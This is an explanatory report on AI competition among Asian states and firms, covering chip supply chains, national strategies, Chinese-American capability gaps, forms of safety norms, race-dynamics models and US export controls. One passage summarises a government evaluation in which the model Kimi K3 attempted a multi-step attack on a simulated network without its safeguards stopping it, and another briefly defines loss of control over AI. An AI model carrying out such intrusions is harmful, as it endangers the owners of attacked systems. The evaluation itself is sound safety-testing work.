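# AI competition in Asia: national strategies, firms and the rules for safe AI

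## Who supplies what in Asian AI, and what counts as a safety norm

Asian governments and companies are competing for computing power, data and capable AI models, and for the business of supplying them. China has the region's strongest model developers. Taiwan and South Korea make the processors and memory that most large models run on, and Japan supplies materials and machinery to the chip factories. India, Singapore, Vietnam, Malaysia and the Gulf states compete for engineers, data centres and customers. All of them depend on one another and on the United States, which has the leading chip designer, Nvidia, and the most capable models. The same governments and firms decide how safe the models have to be, and a rule that slows a company down hurts it more when a rival is close behind.

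### How a model is made and sold

A large language model is a program that produces text, computer code or actions by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Training takes a great deal of compute, or processing power, most of which comes from specialised chips.

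AI chips start as silicon wafers, thin discs on which factories build circuits. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Sumco, make about half of the world's supply, and a third, Tokyo Electron, sells machines that coat and etch the wafers. Nvidia designs most AI processors but relies mainly on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. Taiwan makes more than 90% of the world's advanced chips, according to *From strategic upgrading to sovereign AI* (Buzna, 2026). Advanced chipmaking is therefore a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that one state or firm can block others' access. In China, Huawei designs its own processors as a substitute for Nvidia's.

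AI chips sit beside high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, hold nearly 80% of the market for this memory, Asia Times reports.

Operators then install the processors by the thousand in data centres, which need land, cooling and a great deal of electricity. A developer can own a data centre or rent time in someone else's. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that data centres elsewhere in Asia have rented capacity to Chinese firms. This matters because American export controls forbid the sale of listed goods abroad or require a licence for it. Power is less of a problem for China. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, notes that the country generates about twice as much electricity as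 the United States but is still short of the advanced chips and memory needed to turn it into compute.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model a huge amount of text and adjusts its weights to improve its predictions. Qian argues that Chinese and American developers draw this text largely from the same internet, where only about 1.1% of content is in Chinese. Post-training then uses smaller, specialised material, such as worked problems and graded attempts at tasks, to make the model useful and to shape what it refuses. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. A developer can also train its model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, which is called distillation. In September 2026, three US agencies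 accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models.

Researchers measure the compute used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training R1, the model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that shook stock markets in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its estimate for Grok 3, which the American company xAI released a month later, is nearly ninety times as high. Both models score about 139 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, so compute, though it evidently matters a great deal, does not alone determine how capable a model is.

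The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (whose models are called Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen) and ByteDance, whose Doubao earns more than any other Chinese AI app. Most of them released new flagship models during 2026, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The rest of Asia has fewer major developers: Naver and LG in South Korea, Sarvam AI in India, and Noetra, a new Japanese consortium led by SoftBank and Sony.

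A developer releasing a model can keep the weights and sell access, usually by the token (a fragment of a word). Moonshot, for example, charges $2 per million tokens that a customer sends to its Kimi K3.1 Pro and $10 per million that the model returns. A developer can also publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify, which makes the model open-weight. Once others have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot recall them the way it could switch off a service it runs itself.

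### What each government wants

Many of these governments speak of sovereign AI, a state's effort to control the models, compute and data it relies on. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, treat this as a matter of degree. They score a country between 0 and 1 on data (D), compute (C), models (M) and norms (N), the last meaning local languages and values, and add up the scores with weights that reflect what the government cares about:

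S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N

The score for models rises with direct spending on them and with the product of data (D) and processors (C). In this scheme, processors add to a country's control over models only if it also has usable data, and vice versa. The weights are assumptions, but the formula gives one reason a government that buys chips might also pay to collect text in its own languages.

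China's government wants to spread AI throughout the economy while relying less on foreign chips. Mint reports that the country's "AI Plus" initiative aims for AI agents and new intelligent devices to pass 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

South Korea is trying to build on its strength in memory chips by developing its own computing capacity and AI models. The government, Samsung and SK Hynix have announced nearly $600 billion for two new chip plants.

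Japan has an ageing population and a strong robotics industry, and its government has chosen to focus on "physical AI", meaning AI in robots, vehicles and factories. It aims for $65 billion in public and private investment by 2040.

Taiwan wants to keep the most advanced chipmaking on the island, but it also wants to do more with AI than make the hardware. In 2024 it set aside $3 billion over three years for data centres and computing capacity. Energy is the weak point, as Taiwan closed its last nuclear plant in 2025.

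The Indian government's IndiaAI Mission, worth about $1.1 billion, funds shared computing capacity and models that work in the country's many languages. India's larger opportunity may be in adapting and running AI for other people's businesses, according to Kumar (2026) in *Asia’s different routes to AI advantage and what Australia must learn*.

Singapore is too small to do everything, so it aims to be the place where chips, capital, research and multinational firms connect. Vietnam wants to move from assembling and testing chips to making them. It plans to train 50,000 chip engineers by 2030 and restricts exports of unprocessed rare earths, minerals that electronics makers need.

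The states that host data centres want more from the business than rent. Malaysia has an electronics industry to build on. Saudi Arabia has set up a state-backed company, HUMAIN, to develop Arabic models, and the United Arab Emirates is working with Microsoft to run its government on AI by 2027.

Which country is ahead in AI depends heavily on what one counts. Kumar scores 48 economies across energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications, and places Singapore second, South Korea third and China seventh. On models alone, Singapore would not rank above China. The ranking is one scholar's construction, but a country can indeed do well out of AI without building a leading model. Asia Times describes the smaller East Asian powers as trying to become indispensable rather than self-sufficient. That is also the more realistic goal, since not even China or the United States controls the whole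 supply chain.

### How close Chinese models are to American ones

Most estimates put American frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time) four to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. From 2023 to December 2025, every model at the top of Epoch AI's index was American, and Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026, a test by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI is part of one of the competing governments, but its result is close to Epoch AI's.

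Scores on particular tests can make the gap look much smaller. In October 2026 Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, put it at a record low of 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026). He compared the best scores on LiveBench, a public ranking, where a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Only three of the top 15 models on the ranking were Chinese. A 3% difference in score is also a poor guide to how far behind in time Chinese models are, because the last few points on a test can be the slowest to gain.

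Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, rebuilt its index so that 60% of it rests on questions or answers that developers cannot see. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page had listed Moonshot's model in fourth place with 55 points under the old version. Under the new one it scored 46, against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. (The company counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although Moonshot had not yet published the weights.) The gap may have grown because developers had been tuning their models to the public tests, or because the American models may be better at the new coding and science tasks that Artificial Analysis also added. The total scores are not enough to separate the two explanations.

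By late November, Ahmed had Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47. The "nine months" in that article's headline is a projection of how far Chinese models may fall behind, not a measurement. Rankings also depend on when they are made. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, fell from third in the world in July 2026 to ninth by September without getting any worse.

Several widely quoted figures for how far open-weight models lag cover only cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, and not general ability. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, put the best open-weight model 4 to 7 months behind in mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put a later model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind.

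Whether the gap has "effectively closed", a claim Mint quotes from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, depends on the test and the date. Qian, writing in December 2026, finds China still months behind on general benchmarks and blames the shortage of chips and memory far more than any lack of talent or data.

### Four kinds of safety norm

A safety norm is a shared expectation about how developers and governments handle the risks of AI. It can take four forms, which differ mainly in the consequences of ignoring them.

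- Binding law. The state can punish a breach. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, are an example. They come with model filing: a service open to the public must pass a security assessment and register before launch.
- Technical standards. These turn a general duty into procedures that an engineer can follow. A Chinese national standard, GB/T 45654, in force since November 2025, sets out how providers should screen training data and test a model's answers. It is formally voluntary, but a company that wants to register its service has good reason to follow it.
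- Company commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Samsung, Naver and Z.ai (then named Zhipu) joined American and European firms in promising to publish plans for managing severe risks, and to hold back a model if they could not keep those risks within limits. A firm that breaks such a promise mostly risks its reputation.
- International agreements. At the same summit the leaders of South Korea, Japan and Singapore, with several Western governments, adopted the Seoul Declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI. China did not join. The declaration has no penalties and no inspectors.

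One form of safety norm can shape another. A regulator can write a company's promise into law, and a standard can help specify what a vague treaty means in practice. AI safety institutes often do the technical work this requires. They are public or state-backed bodies that test advanced models and develop methods for testing them. Japan, South Korea and Singapore each have one.

### Two meanings of "safety"

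People who agree that AI should be safe may mean different things by "safe". One meaning is content control, which involves keeping a model from producing material that is illegal, fraudulent, unsuitable for children or, in China, politically forbidden. The harm comes from what people read, see or hear, and a regulator can check for it by asking the model thousands of questions and reading the answers.

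The other meaning is preventing catastrophe. That includes misuse, such as using a model to attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Testers assessing these risks need to find out the most a model can do, which takes different methods.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which Moonshot's model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no live defenders. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The American models had their safeguards switched off for the test, so the comparison is only of skill. A test for forbidden content would have missed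 all of this, because a chatbot can refuse every banned political topic and still help break into a computer system.

The distinction is easy to lose in Chinese because the word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". It appears in the Chinese terms for workplace safety, cybersecurity and national security. When Lu Wei, vice chairman of the Cyber Security Association of China, says in Mint that "high-level security" safeguards innovation, the original word is presumably *anquan*, and readers can't tell from the English alone whether Lu means protection from censorable content, hacking or AI that escapes human control. English usage is not much steadier, as Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

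## How competition can weaken or strengthen safety rules

Competition can give developers and governments reasons to take less care over safety, or more. A company may cut its tests short to release a model before a rival does, and a government may lighten its rules to attract a data centre. A state that controls a scarce input can use it to change what others do. An exporter may take extra care because foreign customers buy only what they trust. These pressures can occur together, so it is hard to tell which is at work in a given case.

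### The race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

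A team that builds a successful AI gets a payoff of 1. If a rival builds it, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. In a disaster, everyone gets 0. A team therefore does not mind who wins when e = 0, and losing is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D (Δ in the paper). If the leader chooses safety s and wins, the follower can expect (1 − e)s. To win instead, the follower has to set its own safety just below s − D, and can then expect almost s − D. It prefers to cut corners and win when

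s − D > (1 − e)s, or s > D/e.

The leader can therefore afford safety of at most D/e, or complete safety if D is at least as large as e.

If the leader is ahead by D = 0.2 and enmity is e = 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of up to s = 0.4 without giving the follower a reason to undercut it. At s = 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if it lets the leader win and at most 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 if it undercuts, so it gains nothing by undercutting. With e = 1, the leader can maintain only s = 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the teams are exactly level, neither can maintain any safety without being undercut.

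So the danger is greatest when rivals are closely matched and hostile. More teams increase the danger when capabilities are public, because the gap between the best two tends to shrink. The percentages depend on the assumption that each unit of safety reduces performance by exactly one unit, so they are not forecasts.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found that more information about teams' capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and µ, where a high µ means that skill matters more than corner-cutting. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both teams know both capabilities. Teams that learn they are close in capability take fewer precautions.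 In other cases, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. With e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 78% when capabilities are private and 67% when they are public.

The result depends partly on the assumption that the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. In their model of two states, i and j, with scores k, the chance that i wins is

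exp(m·k_i) / (exp(m·k_i) + exp(m·k_j)).

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. At m = 0 the winner is random, and as m grows the better performer becomes certain to win. When information is public, states may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut corners on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the relaxing effect is stronger unless small leads are highly decisive. They cite the Manhattan Project as a case where ignorance did harm. American scientists feared a German bomb, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to support the American one if he had known that Germany would fail.

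*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, the leader stops at some distance ahead of the safety research and waits. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

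This is nearly the reverse of the 2013 finding, but the two are compatible. In a single race, a team can use information to judge how little it can do on safety and still compete. In a long race, each side can also use it to check that the other is holding back. AI is more like the long race, because developers release new models every few months. Public rankings already show roughly how far apart the released Chinese and American models are, but outsiders know much less about the models that companies use internally.

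### Where the race model fits badly

The model has a single finish line and a prize only for the winner, whereas real AI companies can come second and still make money. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) shows that competition can still be dangerous in a less extreme contest. In its model, three companies choose how much compute to spend on making their AI models more capable. If all three race, they get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that binds all three lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the risk to about 4%. If only one company slows to that pace, the others slow only part of the way. If all three race but must spend a quarter of their compute on safety research, the risk is still 54%. The inputs are assumptions from a scenario, so the contrast between a common rule and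 lone restraint is more useful than the percentages. Gan applies this contrast to the accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

Another weak point is what states want. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives each state a payoff equal to its own capability minus its rival's, with the rival's weighted by a rivalry coefficient ψ:

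U_i = m_i − ψ·m_j

In what economists call a prisoner's dilemma, two rival states race because a state that pauses alone loses ground, even though both would be safer if neither raced. The model leaves out the risk of a disaster that hits both sides, so it almost has to predict a race. The argument for leaving this risk out is that defeat by a rival feels immediate, while losing control of an AI system is a future risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes the shared risk and argues that self-interest could lead two countries to a moratorium. Whether a race is inevitable thus depends a good deal on how governments weigh catastrophe against defeat, which none of these models can measure.

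The 2013 model also treats a wide lead as safe because it assumes that only the winner's precautions matter. That assumption is doubtful for AI, since a developer months behind the frontier can still release a model that helps people break into computer networks, as the British and American tests of Kimi K3 showed. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser affects safety.

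*Safety Not Guaranteed* models how states decide when to deploy a risky technology. In the model, the state that is behind holds back until it catches up, provided that hostility is moderate or its own capability is low. A wide gap may not be safe when the rivals are very hostile and capable, which matters for any policy that aims to keep China behind.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some support to the idea that falling behind makes people reckless. The experiment paired up 338 participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. An unsafe move advanced a player 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more, but raised the chance of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, participants facing a maximum of 90%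 were no more careful than those facing 60%, and participants' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

Players were more likely to make an unsafe move when their opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also took more risks, but that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original hypotheses had failed, so the patterns need a new test. A setback also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas in the race models all players share the disaster.

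Authority over AI is divided within both the United States and China. Wu (2025) points out in *Techno-Federalism* that American states lead in regulating AI while the federal government takes a limited role, and that Chinese local governments carry out national policies and experiment with their own. Whether a promise made in Washington or Beijing is kept therefore depends partly on state and local governments.

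### Rules that attract investment and rules that travel

Governments can compete for investment by loosening their rules. If a company can build its data centre or laboratory in any of several countries, each government has a reason to set slightly looser rules than its neighbours. The host country gains the jobs and tax revenue, while part of any harm falls abroad. The governments may all end up with weaker rules than they would have chosen together. This can happen whenever investors can go elsewhere, even if the technology isn't dangerous and there is no race to superintelligence.

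A commentary in Taiwan News suggests that competition discourages Japan, Taiwan and South Korea from adopting stricter AI rules. All three want to be Asia's AI hub, and all three have passed AI laws with light duties or delayed penalties. The commentary proposes common test methods and shared incident reports, so that each government could tighten its rules with more confidence that the others would do the same. This explanation is plausible, but light laws are weak evidence for it because they can have other causes. Japan has long preferred ministry guidance to enforceable duties, and a legislature may think it too early to write detailed rules.

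Companies also take part in this competition. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Laura Edelson and Stefan Bechtold, examines how firms and governments use regulation strategically. If rules differ, firms can shop around for the lightest, but they also have to pay to comply with several systems. That cost gives even a company that dislikes regulation a reason to support common standards.

Rules can also spread from a large market. This is usually called the Brussels effect, after the seat of the European Union's main institutions. The effect is *de facto* when companies apply one market's rules everywhere because separate versions of a product would cost more, and *de jure* when other governments copy the law. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) treats the spread as a matter of degree. This suits AI because a developer might use the same safety tests worldwide but add a warning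 label only where the law requires one.

Competition can weaken safety rules or spread them to other countries, depending partly on which activities the rules cover. A company can avoid a rule on training models in a country by training them elsewhere. If the rule applies to serving customers in the country, the company can avoid it only by giving up that market. South Korea's AI law is partly of this second kind. *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia*, by two former American diplomats, Haggard and McKinney (2026), explains that the law covers foreign systems that affect the Korean market and requires large foreign developers to appoint a local agent.

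They go too far in concluding that Korea's rules apply in practice to every frontier developer because all of them have Korean users. A developer can often meet a duty in its Korean service without changing anything elsewhere, and Korea is a much smaller market than the EU. Their argument that Asia's rules matter more while other governments hesitate is stronger. The EU has postponed some of its main duties on high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and the United States relies on voluntary cooperation from developers. But the European delay is not clearly a case of regulatory competition, since Haggard and McKinney attribute it to standards and tools that were not ready.

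### Leverage over scarce inputs

Companies and states sometimes lack the alternatives that competition for investment assumes. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain how a state can turn others' dependence on it into power. International networks of money, information and goods tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers join where most others already are. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

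The paper's main example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. In 1977, about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016, about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries depended on it, and the United States and its allies could use it to track payments and cut off a country's banks.

A state with a hub on its territory also needs laws and agencies that can make the hub's owners obey. The United States could collect vast amounts of information from American internet companies, but it had no comparable legal means to make them cut off other countries. The hub must also be hard to replace. Fishman, writing in Foreign Affairs, puts the threshold at a near monopoly, such as Nvidia's share of more than 85% of the market for AI chips or China's share of roughly 90% of rare-earth refining. Farrell and Newman note that oil does not qualify, because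 buyers have many sellers.

Governments with authority over the few companies that make AI chips could, in principle, use this chokepoint to improve safety by requiring buyers to test their models, or data centres to report very large training runs. Haggard and McKinney suggest that South Korean and Japanese standards have extra influence because the two countries supply memory chips, silicon wafers and chipmaking equipment. But they give no example of either government making those supplies conditional on AI safety, and a law about AI systems does not by itself give the South Korean government power over companies that buy the country's memory chips.

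The hubs are also spread across several countries, so their governments would have to act together. The "Chip 4" group, which the United States proposed in 2022 with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, has produced little coordination. Taiwan News blames political tensions among the group's members and pressure from China.

So far states have mostly used such leverage against rivals. In the race model, cutting off a competitor's chips should widen the leader's lead, which allows more safety, but it is also likely to increase enmity, which allows less. If the lead D rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity e rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader can still choose a safety level of only s = 0.4, so the restriction holds the rival back without making anyone safer.

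Targets can also retaliate through a chokepoint of their own, as China did with rare earths in 2025. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Weaponizing Interdependence*, Washington then rolled back tariffs and narrowed some proposed export restrictions. China had closed its market to American goods at the same time, so these changes cannot be attributed to rare earths alone.

States that depend on a hub can also try to do without it. After the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers in 2018, China's government began to rethink its reliance on foreign chips, and it has since discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200 processor. Each use of a chokepoint gives the target a stronger reason to build a substitute. Once the target has one, the state that held the chokepoint can no longer use it, either to compete or to promote safety.

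### Safety as a selling point

Safety can also help firms sell AI. A bank or hospital that buys an AI system does not want it to leak records or invent facts, and may pay more for one it trusts. Haggard and McKinney advise anyone proposing safety measures in Seoul or Tokyo to argue that the measures make Korean and Japanese AI exportable. Both governments want national AI industries, so they are more likely to accept a rule that helps those industries sell abroad than one that looks like a foreign constraint.

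Competition rewards safety only if buyers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models this as a race in which teams share the market in proportion to their speed, but a team that skips precautions may be exposed and then sells nothing. If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast as a careful rival, its market share rises from 50% to 60%. Leaving aside the cost of the precautions, skipping them is then more profitable than taking them as long as the chance of exposure is below one in six. If skipping them makes the team three times as fast, its share rises to 75% and the threshold to one in three, so more outside testing is needed to make precautions the more profitable choice.

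Most developers also sell to other companies, which build products on their models. In one earlier model of this supply chain, weak regulation can backfire. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) does not find this effect when it includes bargaining between the developer and its customers and competition among those customers. Details of market structure can apparently determine whether a modest rule helps or harms.

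Even well-informed customers care mainly about harm to themselves. A hospital will notice wrong diagnoses long before it asks whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon. Marketing models as safe is therefore likely to improve reliability and content control more than it helps prevent catastrophe. Large customers or governments could change that by refusing to buy models that have not passed tests for dangerous capabilities.

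### Predictions that separate the four

Events often fit more than one explanation. A government may delay a law both because it is racing other countries and because it wants to attract investors. The timing of a change, and who makes it, can help distinguish between these explanations.

- **Race.** Developers shorten tests or drop safeguards soon after a rival draws level, even where the law has not changed. They take more time when their lead is comfortable.
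- **Regulatory competition.** Governments cut or postpone duties when a mobile investor is choosing a site or a neighbour offers lighter terms. If a large market's rules are spreading instead, companies apply them in countries that do not require them, or other legislatures copy the text.
- **Chokepoint leverage.** Access to chips, minerals or models changes with diplomatic relations, whatever the buyer's safety record. The target pays for substitutes that cost more or work less well.
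- **Selling point.** Exporters pay for outside tests that no law requires, publish the results and win contracts because of them. Companies that sell mainly at home do less, and everyone does least about dangers that customers never see.

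## Chips, memory and data centres

A government can limit a rival's compute by withholding the machines and materials that chip factories need, the finished processors and their memory, or the use of processors in data centres abroad. The United States began with controls on chips and chipmaking machines in 2022 and extended them to foreign data centres in November 2026. Between those dates, much of its work was closing gaps that Chinese buyers and their suppliers had found.

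### The American rules up to January 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, began requiring licences to send advanced AI chips, and the machines for making them, to China. It also widened the rules that apply American law to goods made abroad with American technology, as Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) explains. TSMC therefore needs US permission to send an advanced AI chip from Taiwan to China.

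The first rule identified chips partly by how fast they could exchange data with one another, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS replaced that test with one based on performance density, which is roughly a chip's processing power for its size. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop chips from reaching China through intermediaries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. The requirement covered companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. Later changes left some exporters unsure whether this still applied, and BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

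In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added high-bandwidth memory to its export controls. A month later, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide and capped how many chips most countries could buy. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies with easier access, including Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. At the same time it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could breach American export law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

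Until January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally refused licences to send advanced AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory feeds data to the processor, under 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,919 and Nvidia's newer B200 about 36,000, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The TPP limit is thus just above the score of a product that the government had decided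 to allow.

An exporter has to meet several conditions:

- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States for use there.
- The sale must not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples of the chips.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.

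The rule also excludes military users, but it sets no conditions on the safety of the models buyers train. The easier review applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through America on their way to China. This routing allows Washington to collect a 25% tariff on them, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports.

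### What China is short of

Chinese engineers at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 repeatedly said that Huawei's processors were about two generations behind the best foreign ones (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). One engineer rated them below Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. Developers also lose time adapting their models to Chinese chips. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips, and its Atlas 950 SuperPoD links as many as 8,192 processors into one machine. This approach suits a country with plenty of electricity and helps with training, but it does less to cut the cost of each token once a model is in use.

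Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece against further controls. Chip counts understate the gap with Nvidia because each Huawei chip is less powerful than an Nvidia chip.

The gap also shows in spending. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $115.8 billion. Licensed sales to China of its Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, made up $2.4 billion of that, or about 2%, by the figures in CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Chinese companies would evidently buy more if they could. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the controls allow, worth more than $35 billion at list price, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile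 up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times its price a year earlier.

These figures leave out the chips that Chinese developers use abroad or obtain unofficially. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese developers still train frontier models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, which they access through partners in other countries. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a technical study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, which suggest training on Blackwell hardware. Estimates that count only chips inside China therefore understate the compute available to its best laboratories.

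The hardware gap is unlikely to close soon. Projections presented in the US Congress show China making its own equivalent of the H200 in 2028, when the H200 will be about four years old. The finest circuits also require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Chinese contacts told Graylin and colleagues that a usable domestic version was roughly five years away. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that the export controls should stay.

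### Why Beijing held back the H200

Donald Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, the best Nvidia chip that China could legally buy before. The US government later approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

The Chinese government let few of the chips in. By November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for import approval, according to CNA, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. In July, officials had reportedly told companies they could buy limited numbers for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should prioritise Chinese processors for running models.

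If all 600,000 idle chips could work on one job at 40% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, they could do as much computation in about two and a half weeks as Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 3.

Some observers take this as a sign that China is not putting the AI race ahead of everything else. A government that expected the first country with superhuman AI to dominate the rest would presumably want every chip it could get. Marcus, in *Has the Chinese government figured out the fact that GPUs ≠ AGI?*, suggests that Beijing may doubt that more processors lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work. Marcus also lists protectionism, smuggled supplies and fear of hidden backdoors as possible explanations. Graylin and colleagues add some indirect support, finding that Chinese laboratories define AGI as being "smart enough to do human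 work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several.

The other reading is that Beijing wants to stop depending on American chips, even if that hurts it in the short run. Geopolitechs' *To Buy or Not to Buy?* reported while the decision was pending that officials saw H200 purchases as a temporary way to ease a shortage of training chips, and were considering quotas that would rise with the number of Chinese chips a company bought. In an April 2026 speech, Ding Xuexiang, China's executive vice premier, called for "full-chain breakthroughs in core technologies". Trivium China's *Beijing to pursue AI self-reliance at all costs* (2026) connects the speech with the lack of H200 imports. MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* also describes a compromise in which a few important model developers could buy H200s while the government pushed for self-sufficiency.

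Self-sufficiency explains the details better. Beijing made exceptions for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and reserved the everyday work of running models for Huawei and its domestic rivals. But the two explanations overlap. A government willing to lose months now for independence later does not seem to expect the contest to end within months, though it may still be competing over a longer period.

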